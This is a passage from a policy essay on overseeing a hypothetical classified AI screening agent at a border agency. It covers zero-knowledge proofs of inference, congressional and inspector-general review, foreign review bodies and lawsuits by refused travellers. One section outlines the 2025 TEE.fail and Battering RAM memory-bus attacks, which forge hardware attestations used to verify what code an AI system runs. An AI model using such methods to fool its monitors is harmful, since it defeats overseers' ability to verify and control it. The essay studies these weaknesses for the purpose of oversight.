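Large models need many GPUs at once, but the protection available to Schnabl and colleagues in 2025 didn't support that. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin system extends protection across a rack of 72 GPUs. However, a company talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) still called it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system. Outsiders also have trouble judging NVIDIA's GPU protection, which is proprietary, very complex and hard to inspect. For those reasons, Gu, Valdez and colleagues had to reconstruct how it works in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026).

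### Proving the calculation itself

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular set of secret weights turned a given input into a given output. The overseer doesn't have to trust a chipmaker or the machine's owner, but the proof takes far longer than an attestation. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate, which it credits to TOPLOC, that a system called zkLLM would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM on a smaller model. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) tested GPT-2, a model from 2019, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a system for proving how a model was trained.

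| Source | Model size (parameters) | What the system proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DiFR* | 7 billion | One token | 2,646 s |
| *DiFR* | 13 billion | One pass through the model (zkLLM) | 803 s |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | 7 billion | One inference (zkLLM) | 388 s |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | 124 million | 16 tokens | 104 s |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | 774 million | 16 tokens | 526 s |
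| *zkLLMPoT* | 125 million | 512 tokens | 15.7 s |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | 512 tokens | 130.6 s |

The rows aren't directly comparable, since the tests used different hardware and proved different things. Even at the speed in the last row, proving the screening agent's 480,000 daily actions would take about 726 machines running around the clock. Proving the 12 steps of one traveller's case would take 26 minutes. Both estimates are too low, because the agent uses about 2,000 tokens an action and its model may well be much larger than the one in that row. Proofs are therefore more promising for a few disputed refusals than for routine use.

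*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* offers a much faster method. The operator commits to all the model's intermediate values, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals only those along a path through the model. This checks less than a full proof. It also discloses some of the model's weights, which a vendor may not accept.

An auditor with clearance and a copy of the model can run the case again. A model doesn't always produce the same output from the same input, so a small difference wouldn't prove that somebody had swapped the model.

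### The 2025 attacks on Intel, AMD and NVIDIA

In autumn 2025, researchers published WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, three attacks on protected hardware. In each attack, someone with physical access to a server attaches a small device to its memory.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) did the most damage to attestation. Using equipment they built for under $1,000, the researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. Anyone with such a key can sign a false measurement on an unprotected computer. The researchers also passed off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own while running AI software with no protection, and they took signing keys from inside a protected area on AMD's newest server chips.

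The weakness is that the chips always encrypt the same data in the same place in memory the same way, so an attacker who watches for long enough can work out what some of it is. Intel has indicated that an update can't fix this on existing processors. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, thinks waiting for a hardware fix is unrealistic for now.

The chipmakers say they never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) calls them out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation. In an April technical paper, Intel (2026) rated its protection of memory against physical attack as partial for secrecy, partial at best against tampering, and absent against the replay of old data. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is exactly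 the threat this hardware is supposed to address. The companies did publish these limits, but an overseer needs the hardware to protect against attackers with physical access.

Manufacturers do fix other kinds of flaws. In 2026 researchers showed that the operator of some AMD servers could forge attestations without touching the hardware, according to Tom's Hardware. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists firmware updates that address this. But updates don't always restore trust. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports using software alone to extract a root secret behind attestation from an older generation of AMD chips.

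### When the agency owns the machine

A company that rents protected machines can reduce the risk of physical attack by choosing a cloud provider that guards its buildings. Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proof of Cloud* that attestation certifies what code is running but not where, so attestation alone won't confirm that the machine is at that provider. Sakurai proposes that the owner sign a certificate for each of its chips, so that a customer can check that the owner has the machine. The extra check took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. Intel has a similar scheme.

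This doesn't help an IG who suspects the owner. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, and the border agency's technicians can reach the screening agent's servers every day. A certificate from the agency would only confirm that the servers are in a place where its staff could tamper with them. KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, says the attack leaves no trace. It also names large-scale government surveillance as one way an attacker might get access.

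The best protection is for someone other than the border agency to hold the machines, such as the agency that owns the watchlist or a cloud company with cleared staff. If the border agency has to keep them, the IG could record each chip's identity, seal the cases, and require two people from different offices to open the room. Bicakci suggests using chips from more than one maker for important decisions, but the TEE.fail attack weakens that advice because it worked on both Intel and AMD chips.

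Attestation is still worth having on a machine the agency owns. Without it, one official can add a sentence to the instructions in a minute. Forging the attestations would require a skilled technician, time alone with the server, and colleagues who stay quiet. Carrying out an unlawful order would again depend on several people, any of whom might refuse or talk.

A chipmaker could forge attestations without opening a server, because it certifies the keys that sign them. An ordinary official couldn't get Intel or NVIDIA to do this, but a government might. Overseers outside the United States have more reason to worry, because they would be relying on American companies.

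### Checking attestations on a classified network

To check an attestation, the IG needs the chipmaker's certificates, the approved values for its firmware, and a list of the chips and keys the chipmaker no longer trusts. Verifiers usually fetch some of this over the internet, which a classified network can't reach. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes software that compares the values on the customer's own machine but still relies on NVIDIA's online services for approved values and revocations.

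NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes an alternative called Trust Outpost, which keeps copies of this data on site and is meant for networks like these. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it, and someone has to bring in new copies, for instance on a disc once a week.

The lists are out of date between deliveries. If a chipmaker revokes a key on Monday and the disc arrives on Friday, the network will accept attestations forged with that key for four days. The IG can partly fix this by saving every attestation and rechecking that week's when the new list arrives. Rechecking won't prevent wrongful refusals, but it will show which ones to reopen.

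The IG should run the check on its own computer inside the classified network, because the border agency's own verifier could report a match every time. Then only a short result has to leave the network, such as the date, the number of decisions checked and the number of mismatches. If the number of decisions is secret, the IG can report the mismatches as a percentage and give the full count to the intelligence committees.

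## Reviewing classified agents behind closed doors

When a classified agent's attestations don't match, only people with security clearances can find out why. In a closed review, they examine secret material and report their conclusions but not the material itself. In the United States, a few congressional committees, the intelligence agencies' inspectors general and a small privacy board do most of these reviews. The law entitles them to see a great deal, but they usually depend on the agency to find the material and bring it to them, which is a poor way to learn what an AI agent has been doing.

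### What Congress is entitled to know

The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones still being planned, and to report illegal ones promptly. An activity can start without the committees' approval. Under section 3091, agencies can't cite the National Security Act as authority to withhold information from the committees merely because it is classified or would reveal sources and methods.

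Section 3092 of the U.S. Code requires agencies to give either committee any material on intelligence activities that it requests for its work, including the legal basis for those activities. But the section qualifies this duty with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters". An agency can't refuse to produce an AI agent's log just because it is secret, but it can argue about how and when the committee sees it, for instance by offering a briefing first.

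Covert actions, attempts to influence events abroad while hiding the American role, have stricter rules. Under section 3093 of the U.S. Code, the president must sign a written finding that names every agency taking a significant part. The committees normally receive it before the action begins. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may show it only to each party's leader in each chamber and its senior member on each intelligence committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* traces this group, the Gang of Eight, to a 1980 law. The president must explain the restriction to the group in writing and give the other committee members a general description of the finding. After 180 days, the president must let all the members see the finding or explain again why not.

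An agent that ran a secret influence campaign in another country would need a finding, and using it against a second country would probably require a new notice. The screening agent wouldn't need a finding, because routine law enforcement isn't covert action. But the intelligence committees oversee the agencies that supply its watchlist, while other committees oversee the border agency, so each agency could tell its own committee that the other agency has the answer.

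The armed services committees and the defence appropriators oversee the Pentagon's special access programmes, which only people on an approved list may know about. The Pentagon reports on these programmes every year, but for the most sensitive it may inform only the senior member from each party on each of the four panels. The intelligence agencies' equivalents are controlled access programmes. An agency can't create one, add a compartment to one, or spend intelligence funds on a new one until it has told the intelligence and appropriations committees and the leaders of both chambers. The agency must also list its active compartments every year, so if it hides an agent inside one, the committees should at least have the compartment's name.

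Relations between the committees and the intelligence agencies were poor in 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Lawmakers warn acting intelligence chief against major workforce changes* that in June the committees' senior Democrats, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, warned the acting director of national intelligence against making lasting staffing or declassification decisions. After the November elections, Curlee (2026) urged the new Congress in *After Good Faith* to demand answers about what she called an assault on the intelligence community.

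### Urgent concerns

The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community oversees programmes under the director of national intelligence and chairs a forum of the 12 inspectors general who cover the 18 intelligence agencies. An employee who learns that a classified AI agent is breaking the law can file an "urgent concern" with this office. The term covers serious or flagrant abuses in intelligence activities, but not disagreements about policy. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the director then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, the employee may still go to the committees, but must first get the director's instructions on how to do so securely.

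This procedure can stall when the complaint is about the director. In May 2025 a whistleblower accused the director, Tulsi Gabbard, of distributing classified information along political lines, and her general counsel's office of failing to report a potential crime. The acting IG, Tamara Johnson, found the first allegation not credible and couldn't assess the second. According to CBS News, the IG's office closed the case that June.

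The complaint didn't reach the Gang of Eight until February 2, 2026, and it was heavily redacted. *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) gives the two Democrats' account. Gabbard had said her acting general counsel never told her she had to give the whistleblower security instructions, which the whistleblower still hadn't received. When members of the Gang of Eight asked for the intelligence report behind the complaint, Gabbard's office refused to provide an unredacted copy "due to the assertion of executive privilege". Warner and Himes called this unprecedented and asked whether the president himself had asserted the privilege.

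The allegations may well be groundless. Johnson, who rejected one of them, was a career official who had also served under Biden. But her successor, Christopher Fox, is a former Gabbard aide, and The Republic reports that he would have judged the complaint non-urgent, so Congress would never have received it. In *Tulsi Gabbard’s hypocritical chokehold on whistleblowers*, Freedom of the Press Foundation asks why anyone would hide a meritless complaint. It adds that the Whistleblower Protection Act doesn't cover intelligence employees, who have narrower protections.

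If a complaint about the screening agent took nine months to reach Congress, the agent would meanwhile process almost 11 million more applications:

270 days × 40,000 = 10.8 million.

The IG's own access is also limited. The law gives the office "direct access" to all the information it needs, whatever its classification. But according to the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026), the office has no technical means of opening most records held outside the director's own organisation. It has to request them from agency units that may be "closely associated with or even led by subjects" of the investigation. For an AI agent, that could mean asking the team that runs it to export the log. The office reported substantive delays in getting information between October 2025 and March 2026, when it handled 318 complaints and seven "urgent concern" submissions.

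### GAO and the privacy board

GAO has auditors who understand computer systems, but the intelligence agencies mostly keep them out. The CIA has long denied that GAO has any authority to audit it. In a 2011 directive, the director of national intelligence told agencies to cooperate with GAO, but generally excluded intelligence collection, analysis, counterintelligence and funding. GAO might therefore be able to audit how the National Security Agency (NSA) buys AI software, but probably not what an agent does with intercepted messages. Congress is partly responsible. GAO's head told a Senate hearing in 2008 that GAO still had office space at the NSA but didn't use it, because nobody was requesting work there. The screening agent belongs to a border agency, so GAO could examine most of it but might not be allowed to examine the watchlist.

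The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes, and its members can read classified files. It should have five members and needs three to conduct official business. President Trump removed its three Democrats in early 2025, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican. Two of the Democrats sued. A judge ordered their reinstatement, but an appeals court suspended the order, according to MLex's *US appeals court denies en banc rehearing of stay on PCLOB firings* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reports that the court then paused the case to wait for *Trump v. Slaughter*. The government won *Slaughter* in June 2026, which probably weakened the Democrats' case. In November 2026, James's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* still urged the court to protect the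 board.

The board can still publish staff work. Williams has explained that a policy the full board adopted in October 2024 lets staff release reports as long as one member remains. In April 2026 they released a largely favourable report on Section 702, a law that allowed warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes critics who dismissed the report as the work of one member. It also gives figures that the intelligence agencies published the same day. The FBI searched the collected data for information about Americans 7,413 times in 2025, compared with more than 57,000 times in 2023. In their report, the staff worried that the FBI might now be searching too little. Anyone can dispute that because the government publishes the count, and publishing it hasn't exposed any sources.

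### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former government lawyer, thinks AI will make all of these overseers' work harder. In her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, the outer box is the secrecy around national security, and the inner one is an AI model whose conclusions even its designers can't fully explain. In her summary of the same name for Just Security, she says that each makes the other worse.

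Two methods of finding faults don't work on a secret AI system. Outsiders can find faults in a public AI system without understanding the model, by trying it on many cases and comparing the answers, but they can't do this with a secret system. Cleared overseers can find faults in a secret human operation by questioning the people who ran it, but they can't question a model this way, and the official who answers for it may not know why it did what it did.

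Deeks's main remedy is a law modelled on the covert action rules. The president would have to approve very high-risk uses of AI, on the advice of the security agencies and their lawyers, and then notify Congress. The law would also ban AI from nuclear command and control. If Congress can't agree on that, she would have it at least require regular reports. She also proposes a joint committee on AI with permanent staff, an expert board with access to secrets, and more public explanation from the military. Foreign allies and technology companies could also help, because they know some of the secrets and the government needs their cooperation.

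In a podcast interview about *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), Alan Rozenshtein objected that these measures would open only the outer box. Deeks largely agreed, but thought they could indirectly affect the inner one. If committees always ask why a system chose one target over another, officials will have a reason to buy systems that can give some explanation. Congress can also withhold funding until a system becomes more accurate. Rozenshtein pointed out that people also invent reasons for their decisions, sometimes without realising it.

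In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025), Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, accepts the diagnosis but doubts several of the remedies. She argues that covert action notices are designed for separate, identifiable actions, whereas an AI system may run continuously. She asks what Congress would receive, such as the data, a list of it or a simulation, and whether members and their staff could evaluate it. Public explanations could be boilerplate. She doesn't expect AI companies to restrain the government while they are urging it to buy more AI. An expert board would need a much broader mission and more money than the privacy board had even before it lost most of its members.

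Her point about separate actions is the most serious for agents, because a single notice when the screening agent started work would reveal almost nothing about its next 14.6 million decisions. Congress could instead require a notice whenever the agent gets a new tool or permission, the agency replaces the model, officials apply the agent to a new group of people, or the error rate exceeds a set limit. That might produce a dozen notices a year, few enough for a committee to read.

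The inner box, the opacity of the AI itself, is probably less of an obstacle with agents than Deeks suggests. A reviewer with the log and a test copy can find out what the agent responds to, even if nobody can explain why. But this requires access to the system, which a briefing doesn't provide.

A reviewer also needs to read the instructions themselves. Deeks describes an experiment in which 52 programmers, in three groups, wrote software to enforce a speed limit. One group followed the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third a detailed specification. The groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets for the same driving data. If a speed limit leaves that much room for interpretation, a committee learns little from an official's assurance that the screening agent "follows the watchlist rules".

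### Where closed briefings fail

In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended a briefing on the NSA surveillance programme later known as Stellarwind. He then sent Vice President Cheney a handwritten letter saying that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and couldn't evaluate the programme without consulting staff or lawyers, which the secrecy rules prevented. He kept a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices. The programme continued, and the public learned of it from a newspaper in December 2005.

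Leaders still receive some of the most sensitive material only in verbal briefings. KRDO reports that Fox, in his letter about the Gabbard complaint, called this the ordinary practice for sharing intelligence that sensitive with the Gang of Eight. A briefer could truthfully tell the eight that the screening agent refuses 2% of applicants and that officers review difficult cases, but without the log they could not discover that each officer has 72 seconds per case.

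Bringing in an expert is difficult because the agency usually decides who may enter a compartment. In the late 1990s the Senate committee set up a group of outside scientists to advise it, but an agency can still argue that a particular scientist has no need to know. Hiring is also slow, and in March 2026 many of the intelligence community IG's prospective recruits were still waiting for security approval. An engineer picked when an inquiry opens might not be cleared until it is nearly over. Sharing cleared staff is quicker, and the office has arranged intelligence community badges for 41 people from partner agencies to make joint work easier.

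Overclassification can make these shortages worse, and an agent can overclassify quickly. Three of the 12 steps in each screening case involve the watchlist, so 25% of the log is classified if the software marks each entry separately. If it instead marks each case by its most secret entry, all 40,000 cases a day are classified, and an auditor without a clearance can't read any of them. An official could make that change with one setting, and might sincerely think it was the cautious choice.

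Even reviewers who get the documents may be reading them on the agency's computers. From 2009, Senate committee staff investigating the CIA's detention and interrogation programme reviewed more than six million pages on a network the CIA ran for them. The committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, later said that about 920 documents had disappeared from it in 2010. In 2014 the CIA's own inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's part of the network. The review still succeeded, and the committee published a summary of about 500 pages that December.

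### A closed review of the screening agent

Suppose the intelligence committees and the IG want to know whether the screening agent refused anyone unlawfully in November. They could divide the material like this:

| Material | Who sees it | Where | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals, error rates, dates of changes | Committee members and cleared staff | Committee's secure room | Allowed; stay in the committee's safe |
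| Instructions; log with names replaced by codes | IG's reviewers and the committees' technical staff | Read-only terminal in the IG's secure room | Allowed, on a classified computer the agency can't read |
| Full files of selected travellers | IG's reviewers | Same room | Case numbers and findings only |
| Watchlist records behind selected refusals | Reviewers cleared for that compartment | Offices of the agency that owns the watchlist | Findings only, checked for clues to sources |
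| An informant's name | One reviewer, and only if the informant's reliability is in dispute | Same offices | None |

The reviewers should choose the cases and type the searches themselves. If the border agency picked 50 typical refusals for them, they would see only what the agency considers typical. They also need a test copy of the agent on a classified machine, and an official who can explain each change to its instructions. Any reviewer who disagrees with the findings should be able to put a dissent in the classified report.

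The reviewers would then write a public version alongside the secret one:

| Secret finding | Public version |
|---|---|
| A foreign partner withdrew a named record in 2021. It stayed on the watchlist and matched 3,000 travellers. | An out-of-date record led the agent to refuse about 3,000 travellers. |
| Instruction version 212 told the agent to refuse applicants from a named town, after a report from a named source. | For 19 days the agent refused some people because of where they lived. The instruction was unlawful, and the agency has withdrawn it. |
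| The name-matching agent misses listed people if two particular letters are swapped. | The agency has 60 days to fix a weakness in name matching. |

The last public sentence is vague because more detail would help people evade the watchlist. The reviewers could publish more once the agency had fixed the fault.

The agency should get a fixed time, perhaps 15 working days, to object to particular words and explain the harm each would cause. A deadline alone isn't enough. Patel cites the surveillance court's declassified opinions as proof that the government can reveal how a secret programme works. Congress has set a deadline for releasing important opinions, but *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported in September that one was almost two weeks late. By the time it was 72 days overdue, EPIC had sued for its release. The case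 is close to the screening agent's work because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, agencies could also use Section 702 data to vet foreigners who wanted to travel to the United States.

Congress can avoid some of this delay by publishing a summary itself. Both chambers have rules for releasing classified information over the president's objection, though the full chamber has to vote for it. In 2018 the House committee began that process to release its majority's memo on the surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, and the president did not object. Democrats complained that the memo was selective, so a committee should publish any dissent at the same time.

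### Reviewers who log in themselves

Some other democracies give their reviewers more direct access to intelligence agencies' systems. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a senior judge whose office approves the most intrusive warrants and inspects how agencies use them. The agencies must give his staff access to their systems when asked. A panel of outside scientists advises the office on technology and has produced guidance on judging whether a use of AI is proportionate.

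This access didn't prevent a long failure at MI5, the domestic security service. MI5 kept intercepted data on a computer system without proper control over who could copy it or when staff deleted it. It told the commissioner about this in February 2019, although people inside MI5 had known of serious problems for years. The commissioner called its handling of the data "undoubtedly unlawful". In 2023 a tribunal found that MI5 had broken the rules from late 2014 until April 2019. Inspectors visited throughout that time and could have looked at the system, but they didn't know they needed to.

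The Dutch review committee, the CTIVD, also has a legal right to directly access the files of the country's two intelligence services. It has examined automated analysis, including tools that search many online sources at once, and in 2022 found that the law didn't provide a clear enough basis for the more intrusive tools. That year its complaints division ordered the services to delete five bulk datasets, which mostly concerned people of no intelligence interest. Since July 2024 the committee has been able to order the services to stop some cyber operations while they are under way, subject to appeal in court, and no American reviewer of intelligence agencies has a comparable power.

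Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) has the right to see almost anything except cabinet confidences. It has had trouble using this right at the signals intelligence agency, which for years wouldn't let it search the files independently. Even so, NSIRA examined 2,351 cases in which that agency had disclosed Canadians' identities to other departments. The agency had approved 99% of the departments' requests, but NSIRA found that 28% of the requests were insufficiently justified. In a briefing, the agency would probably have presented its approval rate as a sign that departments were asking responsibly.

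NSIRA has also reviewed a system similar to the screening agent. Canada's border agency uses automated rules, along with officers' judgment, to pick out air passengers for closer checks. NSIRA warned of a risk of discrimination. It had the access it needed, but found that the agency hadn't recorded its choices well enough for anyone to verify that they were all lawful.

These figures come from different kinds of review, so they aren't a basis for ranking the three systems. They suggest that reviewers find more when they can count cases themselves, and that they still need insiders to tell them where to look.

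### Do overseers leak?

Agencies argue that every extra reader adds to the risk of a leak, which can get a source killed. Congress has had security problems before. In 1976 somebody leaked the House's secret report on the intelligence agencies to a journalist, and a newspaper published it even though the House had voted not to release it. In 2018 the Senate intelligence committee's former security director pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters, though prosecutors didn't charge him with disclosing secrets.

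The largest known leaks of recent decades came from people working for the executive branch: Chelsea Manning, an army analyst; Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor; Joshua Schulte, a CIA engineer; and Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman. This is weaker evidence for trusting overseers than it seems, because perhaps a few hundred of the roughly four million Americans with clearances are overseers. Even if overseers leaked ten times as often as everyone else, they would account for very few of the big cases.

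It is more useful to compare the number of reviewers with the number of people who already have access. If 600 officers, engineers and contractors can already see classified parts of the screening agent's log, 12 reviewers increase the number of readers by 2%. If only 20 people know about a covert operation, 12 reviewers increase that number by 60%. The agencies' argument is therefore strong for a few small operations but weak for a system that hundreds of people use every day.

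The intelligence community's inspector general may already have better evidence about leaks. Since 2017, intelligence agencies have had to notify the office within seven business days of opening an inquiry into a suspected leak, although it says agencies could comply more fully. The office could publish a yearly count of confirmed leakers by employer without revealing secrets. Confidential complaint channels that don't work may also cause leaks, since an employee whose complaint has made no progress in nine months has more reason to call a journalist.

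Reviewers can reduce the risk of leaks by reading on terminals that block copying and log every file they open. The border agency shouldn't hold that log, because it would show which officials the reviewers suspected. The IG could keep it and file a daily hash of it with a court, so that any later change to the log could be detected. If something did leak, investigators would then have a reliable list of who had read it.

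## Bringing an agent's conduct before a court

A committee can learn from a closed review that the screening agent broke the law, but the review gives no remedy to the travellers the agent refused. A court can order the agency to explain itself, reconsider a case or drop an unlawful instruction. To get such an order, a traveller has to show an injury and prove what happened, and most of the proof is in the agency's secret files.

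### Who can sue

One example is the traveller in log entry 44,706, whom the screening agent refused at 2:14 am on 3 November. She is a foreign engineer who earned her doctorate in the United States and has a job offer there. She doesn't know that somebody added a line about her home town to the agent's instructions the evening before.

Congress may have barred her from challenging the decision in court. For ESTA, the real travel authorization, no court may by law review a decision on a traveller's eligibility. She could apply for a visa, but courts rarely review visa refusals either. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors argued that the refusal of a Belgian speaker's visa violated their own free speech rights, and the Supreme Court asked only whether the government had a reason that was legitimate on its face.

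Even if Congress hasn't barred suits over the screening agent, foreigners abroad usually can't claim constitutional rights. But in 2012 a federal appeals court let Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian architect whom officials had put on the no-fly list, do so. The court held that her years of study at Stanford gave her enough of a connection to the United States. The engineer could make the same argument.

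Her injury is easy to show because she has a refusal notice. People whom an agent mishandles but doesn't refuse have a weaker case. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had compared only first and last names when it flagged 8,185 people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them sue because the agency had sent their reports to businesses, but held that the other 6,332 had no concrete injury. By that reasoning, a traveller whom the screening agent wrongly matches and then approves can't sue.

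Secret surveillance is even harder to challenge. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists couldn't contest a surveillance law because they couldn't prove the government was about to intercept their own calls.

An agency can also try to end a lawsuit by giving the claimant what she wants. It might approve the engineer's application the week she sues but leave the instruction in place for everyone else. *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) makes this harder. The government had taken a man off the no-fly list and promised not to put him back on it for the reasons it then had. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this wasn't enough to end his case.

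### Learning that an agent decided, and getting the log

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the main law on how US agencies make decisions, generally entitles a person to a brief statement of why an agency denied her request, but the statement needn't mention AI. OMB's 2024 guidance told agencies to notify people when AI led to a decision against them, but M-25-21 replaced it in 2025 and dropped that duty. The engineer might guess that AI was involved from the hour and speed of the reply, or find the agent in the public inventory. She could also make a freedom of information request, though these often end in lawsuits. The American Civil Liberties Union had to sue in April 2024 to find out how the NSA uses AI, as Common Dreams reported.

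Once she sues under the APA, the agency must file the administrative record, which is the material its decision-maker considered. The agency assembles this record, and judges presume it is complete unless the claimant has good evidence that it isn't. The border agency might file the application, the notice and a sealed page about the watchlist. She should argue that the agent was the decision-maker, so everything it read belongs in the record, including version 212 of its instructions. All of this amounts to only 12 log entries and a page or two of text. If the agency has lodged its daily roots with a court registry, the judge can use them to check that nobody has rewritten this material.

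The instructions matter because the agent's stated reason was a watchlist match. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court compared an official's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census with the evidence of how he had reached the decision, and found the reason contrived. A judge with both version 212 and the notice could make the same comparison.

### The legal grounds

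Due process requires fair procedure before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a judge weighs how much the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to go wrong, how much an extra safeguard would help, and what the safeguard would cost the government. Suppose the engineer asks for an officer to review every refusal. At ten minutes each, that would take

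800 × 10 minutes ≈ 133 hours a day,

or about 17 officers. If they found that 5% of the refusals were wrong, the review would save 40 people a day from a mistake. A judge could well think that worth the cost. The weak point in her claim is that a first-time applicant probably has no liberty or property interest in being let in, and without one the judge never gets to the weighing.

The APA doesn't require such an interest. A court must set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", including one that ignores important evidence or rests on a reason the law doesn't allow. The court judges the decision by the reasons the agency had at the time, so the agency's lawyers can't ask a language model to write a better explanation after she sues.

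### Early cases about algorithms

Idaho used a formula to set the budgets for disabled adults' care under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. When the state cut many of these budgets, its notices didn't explain why, and it at first called the formula a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an order stopping the cuts until the state sent proper notices. Once the claimants' experts could examine the formula, they found it relied on badly flawed data, and in 2016 the trial judge ruled that the formula itself was unconstitutional.

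*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) dealt more directly with confidentiality. The school district wanted to dismiss teachers partly on scores from a private company's software. The company kept its source code secret, and the teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores. The district admitted that it couldn't correct one teacher's score without rerunning the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' scores. Judge Stephen Smith, whose writing on sealed orders later inspired Frankle and his co-authors' ledger, let the due process claim go to trial, and the district settled.

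Smith wrote that if a secret algorithm can't satisfy due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy of using it and leave the trade secret alone. He didn't order the company to publish its code. Under this approach, an agency can protect its vendor's secret only by giving up the decisions that depend on it. This would help the engineer less than it helped the teachers, because the teachers had a property interest in their jobs.

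### Generative AI in court

In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities cancelled more than 1,400 grants. Scholars' groups sued, and DOGE staff testified in depositions that they had pasted short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each one related to diversity, equity and inclusion. They told it to answer in under 120 characters. In May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that using ChatGPT to select the grants was no excuse. The letters to grant holders hadn't mentioned ChatGPT, so without depositions the judge might never have learned about it.

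In November 2025, Judge Sara Ellis ruled in Chicago on immigration agents' use of force. Body-camera footage showed an agent giving ChatGPT one sentence and several images and asking it to write his report. Ellis noted that this undermined the credibility of the agents' reports and might explain their errors. An appeals court had put her order, which it considered too broad, on hold.

In both cases, people chose to use a chatbot, and the judges could hold them responsible. No American court seems to have ruled on a decision that an agency's AI agent took by itself. The European Union's top court came close in 2022, in a case about screening air passengers against set criteria. It held that police can't use self-learning systems that change those criteria without human review, partly because passengers who couldn't find out why the system picked them would have no effective way to challenge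 their selection.

### What the traveller sees when the evidence is secret

Judges have several ways to use secret evidence, and they differ mainly in how much reaches the person who sued.

| Method | Who reads the secret part | What the engineer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Review by the judge alone | The judge | The ruling, with passages blacked out |
| Protective order | Her lawyers and experts, and sometimes she herself | What the order allows. It suits trade secrets and personal files |
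| Cleared counsel | A lawyer with a security clearance | Only what the lawyer may repeat, which can be nothing |
| Summary | The judge, and any cleared lawyer | A line such as "An instruction in force on 3 November referred to your home town" |
| State secrets privilege | Nobody on her side, and sometimes not even the judge | Nothing. The evidence leaves the case, which may then end |

Summaries work best in criminal trials. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, the government can offer a summary or an agreed statement of facts in place of a secret document. If the judge finds this unfair to the defendant and the attorney general still won't release the original, the judge can dismiss the charge. The government therefore has a reason to write a useful summary. The act doesn't apply to civil suits, where withholding evidence usually hurts the person suing, so the border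 agency would have no such reason.

A judge can press an agency to explain its decision. In 2014 a court in Oregon held that Americans on the no-fly list had a right to know they were on it and to get the reasons, as far as security allowed. The government changed its procedure, and an appeals court later accepted the new one, under which some people receive an unclassified summary that leaves out much of the evidence.

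In Britain's closed hearings, a security-cleared barrister called a special advocate reads the secret evidence and argues for the claimant, but generally can't discuss the case with her afterwards. American law has a similar arrangement for permanent residents facing the Alien Terrorist Removal Court. Congress created that court in 1996, and it issued its first order on July 16, 2026, according to Just Security's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA)*.

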